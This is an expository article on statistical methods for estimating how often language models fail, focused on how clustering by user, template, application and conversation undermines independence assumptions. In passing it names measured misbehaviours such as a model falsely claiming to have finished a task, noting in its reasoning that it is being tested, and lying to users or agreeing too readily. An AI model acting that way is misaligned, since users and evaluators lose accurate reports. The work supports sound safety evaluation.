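# Non-independent queries and clustered failures in estimating how often language models fail

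## Failure rates and what independence assumes

The failure rate of a language model is the long-run share of its responses that show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Developers estimate it by running the model on a sample of queries and counting the failures, then use the estimate to predict how many failures will occur in public use. The textbook formulas for both steps treat every query as an independent draw, like tosses of one coin. Real queries come from people who ask several things in a row, from applications that wrap thousands of requests in the same instructions, and from test authors who rephrase one prompt many times. Failures therefore tend to cluster, and an estimate can be much less precise than the formulas imply.

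*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A test of 2,500 queries is about a millionth of that daily traffic. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

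A query is one input to which the model gives one response; in a chat, the input includes the earlier turns of the conversation. A failure is a response that shows the behaviour in question under a fixed scoring rule, which a second model often applies. The failure rate, written p, is the share of responses that fail unless another unit is stated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a different scoring rule or a different way of provoking harm changes this rate even if the model stays the same. Risk also varies between queries. Jones and colleagues put the same query to a model many times and found that many queries have a small but non-zero chance of producing a bad answer. The failure rate is the average chance of failure over the whole mix of queries.

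Failure rates in ordinary chat traffic are low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 unwanted behaviours in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses for stating in its reasoning that it was being tested to 322.3 per 100,000 for fabricating facts.

### The standard error and the confidence interval

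Suppose 2,000 queries produce 20 failures. The estimate of p is 1%. Another sample of 2,000 would give a somewhat different figure, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across such repeated samples. For outcomes that are either failure or no failure, the binomial standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of queries and the estimate stands in for the unknown p. In the example it is √(0.01 × 0.99/2,000), or about 0.22 percentage points.

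This formula relies on independence at one step. If each failure is scored as 1 and every other response as 0, a single outcome has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance term for every pair of queries, and independence makes all the covariances zero. The total then has variance np(1 − p), and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. With 2,000 queries there are almost two million pairs, so even an average correlation of 0.001 between outcomes would triple the variance.

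A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of 0.56% to 1.44%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this form for language model evaluations with many questions. The 95% means that if a team drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

For rare behaviours, precision depends more on the number of failures than on the number of queries. When p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment and measured harassment at 63.4 per 100,000 responses and extremist content at 4.6. In a sample of 700,000, those rates correspond to roughly 444 and 32 failures, with relative standard errors of about 5%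 and 18%. A test of 2,000 queries from the same traffic would contain, on average, about 1.3 harassment failures and 0.1 extremism failures.

### No failures and the rule of three

Many small tests therefore end with no failures, and in those cases the standard error is useless. The estimated failure rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. This would wrongly imply that 2,000 responses without a failure are enough to prove that the model never fails.

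When n queries produce no failures, the usual approach is to find the highest failure rate p that would still make that result plausible. If the queries are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for all but very small samples because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound of about 3/n the rule of three.

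AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a run with no failures gives an upper bound of about 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 prompts. Such a run makes a rate of 1 in 100 very unlikely but does little to exclude 1 in 1,000. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time, and pushing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. A bound of one in a million would take three million responses without a failure.

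These figures hold for independent prompts. Kaur notes that benchmark authors build many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. The resulting correlation makes a run with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, so the true upper bound on that rate is higher than 3/n.

### Projecting to deployment

For a failure rate p, the expected number of failures in a deployment of N queries is Np, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

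At a failure rate of one in a million, a deployment of a million queries has one expected failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Both figures hold because the expected value averages over several outcomes: no failures (37% of the time), exactly one (another 37%), two (18%), and three or more (8%). At 2.5 billion queries a day, the chance of at least one failure is indistinguishable from 1, so the expected number of failures, 2,500 a day, is the more useful figure.

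OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of work by Williams and colleagues, warns that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million. By the same arithmetic, if failures are independent, the run has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one.

The expected number of failures, Np, requires only the right average rate, because expected values add whether or not the outcomes are related. The second formula multiplies the N queries' probabilities of not failing, which is valid only if the deployment queries are independent. Jones and colleagues use a version that gives each query its own probability of failure, but it also multiplies across queries and so makes the same assumption. If failures come in batches, Np stays the same but the chance of seeing any failure falls.

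The upper bound from a clean test can go into the same formula. A test with 520 clean responses doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.57%, which would mean about 14 million failures a day over 2.5 billion daily queries. Even that projection overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that AdvBench prompts resemble what people type into ChatGPT.

### Representative, identically distributed, independent

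Projecting from a test to a deployment usually involves three assumptions, which the phrase "a random sample of queries" tends to run together.

One assumption is representativeness, meaning that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues adopt it openly to isolate the effect of scale, and they caution that even data from a beta test would not cover changes in use over time. The assumption is plainly false for public safety benchmarks when the deployment queries are ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Without a further assumption linking the two distributions, finding no failures in one puts no upper limit on the failure rate in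 the other. An adversarial benchmark might still resemble real attackers' queries, but Kaur did not measure that resemblance.

Williams and colleagues come much closer to sampling real use. They take real conversations, remove the last reply, which an older model wrote, and have the new model write another. Their forecasts of later failure rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent traffic, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Even the recent traffic left out business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files.

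A second assumption is that all queries come from one distribution. Traffic that changes from week to week violates it, and so does a test set that pools several sources. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, failure rates varied more within one model's deployment than between models. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

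Mixing sources with different failure rates does not necessarily make the error bars inaccurate, however. Suppose a test takes exactly 1,000 queries from a coding tool with a failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 from a companion app with a rate of 1.9%, all independent. The overall rate is 1%, and the true standard error is 0.2216 percentage points. The binomial formula gives 0.2225, which is very slightly conservative. The risk is in applying the 1% rate to a deployment with a different mix of the two sources.

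The third assumption is independence, which means that once the distribution is known, learning the outcome of one query doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Together with the second assumption, it makes the queries independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Even a perfectly representative sample can violate independence.

Suppose that all users of a service send the same number of queries. One user in a hundred has saved an instruction that makes the model fail every time, and no one else sees a failure, so the failure rate is 1%. An evaluator could pick 2,000 users at random and take one query from each, or pick 100 users at random and take 20 queries from each. Both samples are representative because every query has the same chance of selection, and over many repetitions both designs give an average estimate of 1%. In the first design the outcomes are independent, and the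 probability of finding no failures is about two in a billion.

In the second design, if one of a user's queries fails, the other 19 fail too. Failures therefore come in groups of 20, and the estimate must be a whole-number percentage. The chance that none of the 100 users has the bad instruction is 0.99^100, or 37%. In that case, an evaluator who applied the rule of three with n = 2,000 would report an upper bound of 0.15%, when the true rate is nearly seven times as high. About one sample in four contains at least two affected users, which makes the estimate at least double the true rate. No user in the example is unusual for the service, so matching test queries more closely to real ones would not help.

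Whether sampled turns are independent depends on how the evaluator draws them. Williams and colleagues selected individual turns uniformly at random, and they state that their binomial calculations rest on i.i.d. sampling. That assumption is reasonable for the log they sampled, because turns picked at random from a fixed log are independent draws from it, however strongly its failures cluster. But the random draw does not cover the following month's traffic, and it does not make the deployment's queries independent of one another, which the formula for the probability of at least one failure requires.

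Benchmarks rarely have even the first kind of protection. Miller observes that reading-comprehension tests include several questions about the same passage, and that a multilingual mathematics test repeats each problem in many languages. Choosing one passage or problem therefore adds a whole set of related questions. A cluster is a group of queries that may fail together because they share a source, such as a user, template, application or conversation. In the saved-instruction example, each user's 20 queries form one cluster.

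## Why failures cluster by user, template, application and conversation

In the saved-instruction example, a user's 20 queries fail together because they share a condition the evaluator cannot see, and no query affects any other. Failures can also cluster because one failure raises the chance of the next. These two causes can look the same in a short log, but they have very different effects on a sample.

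### Shared rates and carry-over

In a milder version of the saved instruction example, one user in 50 has a setting that makes the model fail half the time, and nobody else sees a failure, so the overall failure rate is 1%. If an evaluator knows that a user has the setting, each of that user's responses has a 50% chance of failing, regardless of earlier failures. If the evaluator doesn't know who has the setting, one failure raises the estimated chance that the same user's next query fails from 1% to 50%, because only users with the setting see failures. A user's outcomes are therefore correlated when the user's failure rate is unknown, even though they are independent given that rate.

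Failures can also cluster through carry-over, in which one failure makes the next more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a simple model of carry-over for conventional software, such as nuclear safety systems. In the model, x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the overall rate at x, the chance of a failure after a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). With x = 1% and λ = 50%, that chance is about 0.51%, and failures come in runs with an average length of two.

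Both examples have a failure rate of 1%, a 50% chance that the query after a failure also fails, and a correlation of about 0.49 between neighbouring outcomes. The next comparison is between a thousand users who each send one query and one randomly chosen user who sends a thousand near-copies of the same query.

| Sample of 1,000 queries | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures |
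|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, one query each | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% |
| One user, carry-over | 10 | 5.4 | 0.6% |
| One user, hidden rate | 10 | 70 | 98% |

With a hidden rate, the single user produces either no failures or about 500. The thousand responses measure that user's rate very precisely but provide almost no information about the service. Carry-over is less of a problem here because it fades. In this model, the correlation between outcomes ten queries apart is below 0.001, whereas a hidden rate correlates the outcomes of every pair of the user's queries, however far apart.

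A language model works from its input, so a bad response in one conversation can affect another only if something carries it over. Stored memory can do that, and so can a user who finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals and sends it again. Otherwise, dependence between separate conversations comes from what they share.

### Users

People tend to keep using a chatbot in the way they started. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, tracking how complex their messages were, what tasks they attempted and whether they completed them. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as changes in individual users over time. Heavy users, active on at least 26 days, completed 19.3 percentage points more of their summarisation tasks than people active on ten days or fewer.

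The completion figures are not very reliable, because a model assigned the labels and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of it. Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion partly as a sign of how concrete the user's task was. Their study is good evidence that users differ persistently in what they send, which a user-level failure rate requires, but it did not measure failure rates.

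Language can have the same effect. If a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in one language, people who write in that language are more likely to see a failure in every conversation. Stored memory (notes a service keeps about a user and adds to later inputs) can put the same false fact or odd instruction into each new chat. Hicke and Tomlinson did not test either mechanism, and their Copilot data came only from the English-language interface.

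User clusters matter more when a few users send most of the queries. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined traffic at Alibaba's cloud service. In its chat products, the most active 19% of users sent half of the requests, and the most active 72% sent 90%. Among customers who called the model from their own programs, the most active 15% sent 90%.

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a full year of requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. The dataset contains 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, an average of about 19,400 each, but most users sent relatively few. Most models, including many of the busy ones, received most of their traffic from a small group of users.

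### Templates

A template is fixed wording with slots for the parts that change, such as "Translate the following product description into German" followed by a description. If the fixed wording confuses the model, it does so in every query that uses the template.

Public chat logs contain many templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one that appears in 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a public chat dataset. Removing all near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations, less than five times the number that used this one template. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) traces some of WildChat's repeats to bots that generate images or label data. Hicke and Tomlinson found templates for translation and for picking out names in text.

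Other collections show the same pattern. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from 2023, the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" occurs almost 1,000 times. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes a cleaning step that removed automated-looking prompts, reducing 777,000 English conversations to 295,000. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, often repeat within a month and from one month to the next.

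Researchers usually delete these repeats, which makes sense for studying how people talk or training a model on varied text. But deleting them changes what a failure rate per response measures, because the deployed model has to answer the repeats too. An evaluator who wants the rate for real traffic should keep them but should not treat 1,000 copies as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

### Failure regions

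Software engineers picture this kind of clustering geometrically. Salako and Zhao define a program's failure region as the set of inputs on which it fails. If the region is connected, failing inputs lie next to other failing inputs, so a sequence of similar inputs can enter the region and fail repeatedly until it leaves. Readings from a slowly changing sensor form such a sequence, and so do near-copies of a prompt. A language model's responses usually involve some randomness, so its failure regions have blurred edges, with a high chance of failure inside and a low chance outside.

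Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, mapped such regions in arithmetic word problems. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. They made nine templates from problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each template. They ran three small models many times on each version and counted a failure when a majority vote over several answers was wrong.

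In three pairs of model and template, one value of one variable accounted for more than 80% of the failures:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had 86% of its failures on one template when a ratio of sugar to water had 1 as its water term. The model then converted the cup of water into 16 teaspoons, which the problem did not call for.
- For gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, 82% involved the fraction 2/7. In one case it worked out two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
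- For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% came from problems with an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Suppose a variable takes 20 values equally often, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and one value accounts for 82% of failures. The failure rate is then 1.64% for that value and 0.019% for the others. A test author who happened to leave that value out would report less than a fifth of the true rate.

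Failures cluster when queries arrive in groups from one part of the input space, as when a tutoring app runs a week of exercises on sevenths. Problems drawn at random from the whole set are still independent, even if the model's failures are concentrated in one part of it.

Kim and colleagues also used this concentration to estimate failure rates from fewer sampled problems. Their method starts with random problems, shifts the sampling towards values that produce failures, and repeats this ten times. It then weights each result to undo the shift, so the final estimate still applies to the original mix of problems. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer sampled problems to produce an interval of a given width. Most gains were much smaller, and there was almost no gain for Gemini on a template where it failed 2.59% of the time, because those failures were more spread out.

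The 80% figures probably overstate how concentrated failures would be for users. Most users get a single answer, but the study used majority voting, which filters out one-off errors and leaves those a model makes consistently. Kim and colleagues found that failures became more concentrated as they added votes. The models were also small, and the study left out pairs with too few failures to analyse.

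Inputs can share a failure region without looking alike. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for related prompts in four benchmarks by recording which models did well on each prompt. For comparison, they shuffled each model's scores among the prompts, which preserved the model's average but broke any link between prompts. On three benchmarks, the real scores formed much tighter groups than the shuffled ones. On CommonsenseQA, for example, a measure of group separation was 0.61 for the real scores and 0.29 for the shuffled ones. The difference was small on the fourth benchmark, a news summarisation task.

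Similar meaning explained little of why some prompts had similar results. Prompts with similar wording had similar results only on the news task. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, human explanations of why a model had failed (for example, that it had not added up two numbers) predicted which prompts had similar results, but the text of the prompts did not. Siska and colleagues conclude that common points of failure matter more than similar meaning, so an evaluator who groups prompts by topic may miss prompts that fail for the same reason.

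Their test cannot separate related prompts from prompts that are hard for every model, because the shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. It also compares results across 8 to 14 older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and does not measure how one model's failures correlate. The result is still early evidence that benchmark prompts are not interchangeable. When Siska and colleagues reweighted the prompts to account for these groups, some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings.

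### Applications

An application usually sends the model the same system prompt and tools with every request. Suppose a travel app tells the model to answer every question, and its flight search sometimes returns an empty page. The model may then invent flights for many unrelated customers. Because the customers ask about different trips, a check for duplicate questions would not show that these failures are connected.

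Server records show how much text an application's requests share. Servers save intermediate results for the start of an input and reuse them when a later input starts with the same text. In Alibaba's traffic from customers' programs, 97% of this reuse came from single-turn requests, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to programs with a fixed system prompt. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports that in runs of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, 99% of the reuse between separate sessions was of the system prompt and tool definitions. A problem in shared text can affect every request that contains it, although sharing text doesn't prove that the requests fail together.

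A few applications can send most of a model's requests. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided Alibaba's requests by client, meaning an end user or an application such as a chatbot. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half.

If 29 clients send 90% of requests, two requests picked at random come from the same client at least 2.8% of the time. A random sample of 2,000 requests would then contain about 56,000 pairs from the same client, or more if the 29 clients are unequal in size. Those pairs don't make an estimate for the log itself less reliable, but the following month's failure rate will depend heavily on what those 29 clients do. Xiang and colleagues found that the largest clients' requests were fairly stable in length, but the number they sent varied enough to explain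 much of the change in overall traffic. The average failure rate could therefore change even if each client's own rate stayed the same.

Accounts don't always correspond to applications. One account may belong to a chatbot used by thousands of people. A single source also seems to use many accounts in some cases. Nixon and colleagues show that many accounts became active on one model in the same period, and they suggest that related accounts or a coordinated application may have spread requests to stay under the platform's limits. If so, an evaluator who grouped that traffic by account would count one source many times.

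### Conversations

Turns in a conversation share a user, a subject and often a file or a piece of code, so they have a hidden failure rate in common. Carry-over is also most direct between turns, because each new input includes the model's earlier responses.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly whether errors earlier in a conversation make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically produce a new one.

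Because the experimenters chose the errors, a hidden difference between easy and hard conversations cannot explain the result. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, became less accurate as more errors were planted. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues note that these models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason.

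Reasoning may not be enough in less tidy tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. Scores stayed at 95.1% of the original when the pieces were sent together in one message, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on that answer. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest.

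The conflict with the Qwen3 result may come from a difference between the tasks. Each turn of the running-total task gave a complete instruction for the next step, while the split instructions required the model to drop an assumption it had already built on.

Laban and colleagues also ran each conversation ten times. For the same instruction, the gap between a good run and a bad one more than doubled when the information came in pieces, to about 50 points out of 100. This is what one would expect if an early mistake decides how the rest of the conversation goes, but the evidence is indirect because the study gave each conversation a single score and did not measure the correlation between turns.

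Later papers differ on the cause of the drop and suggest that training can shrink it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92–100% of their single-turn performance in multi-turn conversations, but noted that even frontier models still had a gap between the two. Such training might weaken carry-over, but the turns in a conversation would still share a user and a subject.

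Agents can split a task across many short contexts. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* reports that a task in a research workload called ODR took 39.5 model calls on average, spread over about 33 separate contexts of 1.2 turns each. Most of those calls had no earlier turn in their context that could have introduced an error. But the same research brief appeared in different contexts, so a badly written brief could still cause failures throughout the task.

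### Nesting and crossing

Each turn belongs to one conversation, and each conversation belongs to one user. Two turns from the same conversation share whatever any two of that user's queries share, plus the text of the conversation. Their outcomes should therefore be at least as strongly related as those of turns from two different conversations, and usually more so. This nesting is convenient for an evaluator, because grouping queries by user also keeps each conversation within a single group.

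Templates and users are often crossed, meaning that one template serves many users and one user may send several templates. Grouping queries by user then doesn't capture everything they share. Suppose 100 users each send the same five templates once, for 500 queries in total. There are 1,000 pairs of queries with the same user and 24,750 pairs with the same template. An evaluator who grouped the queries by user would treat all 24,750 same-template pairs as unrelated.

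The extent to which templates are shared across users depends on the service. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues found that requests from different users rarely opened with the same text, which suggests that most customers write their own system prompts and that templates are largely nested within users. In the later part of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found sudden jumps in the number of conversations and of distinct IP addresses, and traced both to prompts with identical templates. Either many people were using the same tool or one operator was using many addresses. Either way, a count of addresses would overstate the number of independent sources.

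Crossing also affects the earlier thought experiment, where a thousand users with one query each gave independent outcomes only because nothing else connected their queries. If all thousand queries came from one template, and one in 50 templates made the model fail half the time, the chance of seeing no failures would again be 98%.

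## Failures per response, per conversation and per user

The failure rate p is the fraction of responses that fail. The same log also has a failure rate per prompt, per conversation and per user, counting each as failed if it has at least one failed response. These rates can differ by a factor of ten or more, and how much they differ depends heavily on how clustered the failures are.

If every user receives m responses and each fails independently with probability p, a user sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 1% and m = 20, that is 18.2% of users. In the saved-instruction example, the rate per response is also 1%, but only 1% of users see a failure. In the milder version, where the setting makes the model fail half the time, about 2% do.

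All three services produce the same number of failures, an average of mp = 0.2 per user, so having fewer affected users means more failures for each of them:

mp = (share of users affected) × (average failures per affected user)

An affected user sees 1.1 failures on average under independence, 10 with the milder setting and 20 with the saved instruction.

The share of affected users cannot exceed mp, because each affected user has at least one failure. When mp is small, the independence formula gives a share just below this limit. A developer who uses the formula to forecast how many people will see a rare failure will therefore tend to overestimate that number and underestimate how often each affected person sees the failure.

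Only clustering within a user's own responses has this effect. If a faulty template reaches many people and each sends it once, the expected share of users affected is the same as if failures were independent, but the actual share varies more from week to week.

### ChatGPT's user and message figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the shares of weekly users and of messages for three kinds of sensitive conversation. The figures describe signs of distress or attachment, not failures by the model, but the same arithmetic applies to any event that a message either contains or doesn't. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

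*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer accounts, reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, an average of 25.7 each. If each message had an independent 0.05% chance of containing a sign, about 1.28% of users (1 − 0.9995^25.7) would show one in a given week, which is 8.5 times the reported share.

The message count is three months older than the shares, but this makes little difference. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sam Altman said ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly active users* reports the figure OpenAI announced at its developer conference in October 2025. If those users still sent only 18 billion messages a week, the prediction under independence would fall to 1.1%. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) gives a count for all ChatGPT products of more than 3 billion messages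 a day, or about 30 per user per week, which would raise the prediction to 1.5%. The prediction would match the reported 0.15% only if users sent an average of three messages a week.

A bigger problem is that the two suicide figures use different definitions. Only the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI did not report the share of users who meet this broader definition, which must be at least 0.15%. If it were 1.28%, the figures would fit independence exactly, so these two figures alone cannot show clustering.

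The other two pairs each use one definition for both units, which makes them better evidence.

| Sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | User share if independent | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.26% | 3.7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.77% | 5.1 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent (definitions differ) | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.28% | at most 8.6 |

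In both matched pairs, the independence assumption predicts several times too many users. Rounding can't explain the gap. A published 0.01% could have been rounded up from 0.005%, but the prediction for psychosis or mania would still be 0.13%, almost twice the reported share. For emotional attachment, the lowest prediction that rounding allows is 0.64%, about four times the reported share.

Unequal activity isn't a plausible explanation either. Some people send far more messages than others, which lowers the prediction a little because a heavy user with several flagged messages still counts as one user. But for this to explain the gap for psychosis or mania, nearly all messages would have to come from people who each sent about 36,000 a week.

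Detection errors are harder to rule out. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. False positives scattered at random would spread flags across more users and hide some of the clustering. But if the detector misclassified a novelist's long conversation about a suicidal character, it could flag many of that user's messages and make the clustering look stronger than it is.

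These figures don't give a failure rate for the model. OpenAI estimates that its update reduced undesired responses in live traffic by 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. On more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, an automated test scored the updated model as 91% compliant. Multiplying the other 9% by the 0.05% of messages wouldn't give a failure rate either, because OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses.

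The clustering of signs still affects these failures, because a model can mishandle a sign of distress only where one appears. If detection were perfect, at most 0.15% of weekly users could receive a bad response to a sign of emotional attachment, even if the model handled every such sign badly. Those users would average about five such messages a week, each of which could receive a bad response.

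### The period over which users are counted

A rate per user also depends on the length of the period counted. Consider people who use ChatGPT every week for a year and send 25.7 messages each week. If signs of emotional attachment occurred independently in 0.03% of messages, 33% of these people would show at least one sign over the year. The weekly share of users showing signs is 0.15%, which would give a yearly share of 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week and 7.8% if they were different people each week. An evaluator can't work out the yearly share from the weekly figures alone, because it depends on how often the same people show signs again.

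The number of messages per user changes too. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If a rare failure had a constant rate per response and failures were independent, almost 50% more of those people would be affected each week, even if the model stayed the same. Comparing the weekly share of users affected under two model versions can therefore mislead if people were more active while one version was in use.

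### Prompts with several responses each

Safety tests often sample several responses to each prompt, so failures can also be counted per response or per prompt. Kaur examines an example from the model card that Anthropic released with Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported four cases in which it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. The rate per prompt is 4/328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

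Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The 4 failures are a count of prompts, so dividing 4 by 1,640 doesn't give the failure rate per response. Nobody can calculate that rate from the model card, because it doesn't give the number of failed responses. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses failed, then between 4 and 20 responses failed, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. The card also reports that in one of the four cases the attack disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which Kaur cites as a description of correlation between responses to the same prompt.

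As Kaur notes, people who use a model receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, which is missing here. The rate per prompt is more useful for judging resistance to attack, because an attacker can resend a prompt until it works. But it rises with the number of responses sampled per prompt. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 41% chance of producing at least one failure in five responses and a 99.5% chance in fifty. A developer could therefore halve the reported rate per prompt by sampling fewer responses.

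Kaur asks developers to report the number of failures and the sample size in the same unit, along with the number of responses per prompt. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact sample size.

Kaur argues that when a human tester adapts each attempt to the last response, the unit should be the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred such probes has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed. Counting each probe as a trial would overstate the number of trials a hundredfold.

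### Conversations and tasks

Some failures can't be seen in any single response. OpenAI says in its account of how ChatGPT recognises context that signs of risk can be spread across several messages. A model might respond acceptably to each message on its own but miss the risk they show together, and a scorer who saw one response at a time would miss it too. Counting failures by conversation solves this. Anthropic, for example, had a model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user or agreeing too readily.

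The failure rate per conversation rises with the length of the conversation. If each response has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a conversation of five responses contains a failure 0.5% of the time and one of 50 responses 4.9% of the time. Two tests of the same model with the same rate per response can produce very different rates per conversation if their conversations differ in length. Carry-over reduces this difference, because some of the extra failures in a long conversation occur after it has already had one.

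For an agent, the natural unit is usually the task. A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unattended needs to know how many refunds will go wrong, more than how many bad model calls each wrong refund involved. "Per response" can also be ambiguous for agents, because one user message may trigger several model calls. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and estimated that by 2030 total model calls could be about twice the number of messages people submit. At that ratio, one failure per 1,000 calls would mean about two failures per 1,000 user messages.

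### Weighting by response or by user

Even when failures are counted per response, an evaluator can average them in two ways. The evaluator can divide all failures by all responses, which gives a user with 100 responses 100 times the weight of a user with one. Or the evaluator can calculate each user's failure rate and average those rates, which gives every user equal weight.

Suppose a service has 10 heavy users with 100 responses each and 90 light users with 10 each. The model fails on 0.5% of the heavy users' responses and 2% of the light users', perhaps because experienced users write clearer requests.

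| Quantity | Heavy users | Light users | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Failures per response | 0.5% | 2% | 1.21% |
| Average of users' own rates | 0.5% | 2% | 1.85% |
| Users with at least one failure | 39% | 18% | 20% |

The last row assumes that each user's responses fail independently at that user's rate. Heavy users' responses fail less often, but heavy users are twice as likely to see at least one failure because they request more responses.

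In general, the rate per response minus the average user's rate equals the covariance between users' response counts and their failure rates, divided by the average number of responses per user. The two rates are equal if heavy and light users have the same average failure rate. If heavy users have a lower rate, as in the example, the rate per response is lower than the average user's rate.

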